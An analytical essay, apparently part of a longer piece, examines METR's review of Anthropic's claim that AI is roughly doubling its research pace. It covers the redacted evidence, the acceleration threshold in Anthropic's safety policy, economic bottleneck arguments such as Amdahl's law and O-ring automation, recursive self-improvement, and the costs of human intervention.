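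A doubling in the rate of progress on well-specified tasks doesn't establish the rate on other tasks. Models might be improving at research judgement twice as fast too, or still at the old rate. METR's time-horizon update found models weaker at judgement than at coding, but a lower level of ability doesn't show how quickly they are improving.

News coverage didn't always include the qualifier. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, summarizes METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could easily assume that the estimate covers everything the systems do.

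### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but can't check how METR combined it with the other evidence or why it credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration.

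The missing details on bottlenecks matter most for the argument about unautomated work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. A sceptic who suspects that computing power or human judgement will soon hold Anthropic back therefore can't see what METR examined.

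Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and the redactions may therefore have removed the strongest evidence of acceleration, since a method that works well is worth hiding. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the question.

Some usually hidden data on recent internal models became available. Including it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone. METR worked from records of the internal models' scores and didn't ask to test the models itself.

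### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

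In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

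In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which is reasonable, but the findings don't quite prove it. METR compared the current pace with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which falls short if the threshold requires AI alone to double it.

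Acting on an expectation is sensible for a safety threshold, as with the biology tests, but it makes the decision harder to check. Outsiders could compare an observed acceleration with benchmark results, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts, among other things.

### Do the slowest tasks set the pace?

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's argument. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), by Charles Jones, describes production as a chain of steps that can't easily replace one another, so one bad step, such as an unreliable electricity supply, holds back output however good the other steps are. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

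In AI research, the bottleneck could be the judgement needed to choose an experiment or the computing power needed to run it. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for the machines. As AI speeds up the other work, the slow part takes up a larger share of the total time. If half of a job becomes ten times as fast, the other half grows from 50 to 91 percent of the time the job takes.

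Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a related argument about quality in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one poor step can spoil the product, as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. For example, a research project with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of going well, succeeds 33 percent of the time. If AI raises four of the steps to 99 percent, the project succeeds 77 percent of the time, and the step still done by a human becomes the main cause of failure.

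Gans and Goldfarb also assume that people can spend the time they save on the steps they still do. If the researcher uses that time to raise the reliability of the last step from 80 to 90 percent, the project succeeds 86 percent of the time. Automation can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable, which a simple count of automated tasks would not show. But if AI took over one of the original five steps and did it with only 60 percent reliability, the project's success rate would fall by a quarter, to 25 percent.

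### When AI takes over the remaining tasks

As AI automates some tasks, people can move to the work that is left, and AI can then learn to do that too. A task that AI can't yet do therefore limits progress only until someone can speed it up or avoid it. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining hours, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law doubles, from 2 times with half the time automated, to 4 times with three quarters, to 8 times with seven eighths.

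Cotra uses METR's estimate to argue that researchers have already become much faster. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so if the overall rate of progress doubles while compute grows no faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which these two matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find as progress speeds up.

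If that is right, computing power isn't a strict bottleneck, because if it were, no amount of faster labour could have doubled progress. But the figure of ten assumes that faster labour can partly make up for limited compute. It is encouraging that this figure is close to the staff's twelvefold estimate, though it comes from a simple model and the staff's estimate comes from emoji votes.

Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, as faster research produces better models that speed up research again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), summarized on METR's website, examines whether this feedback could sustain itself. That depends on whether the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

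The remaining tasks may also be harder to automate than the earlier ones, because companies start with the tasks AI does best. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon. So the evidence supports the reply for part of the remaining work, but it doesn't show that AI will take over all of it at the same speed.

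### Fewer interventions, but harder ones

The time people spend helping an AI may fall more slowly than the number of times they have to intervene. In its January note on time horizons, METR pointed out that a model with twice the horizon might need half as many interventions, but would probably fail in more complex ways that take more work to fix. Bainbridge described a similar problem for plant operators, who were left to handle the difficult moments after automation.

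Suppose an engineer used to step in ten times during a task and spend six minutes each time, or an hour in total. With a better model, the engineer steps in five times, but each problem takes ten minutes to understand and fix. Interventions have halved, but the engineer's time has fallen only from 60 to 50 minutes. If each problem took more than 12 minutes, the engineer would spend more time with the better model than with the old one.

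METR says that converting time horizons into an estimate of research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools could provide this data. The same records would show how many of a lab's working hours go into the 80 percent of code that AI writes.
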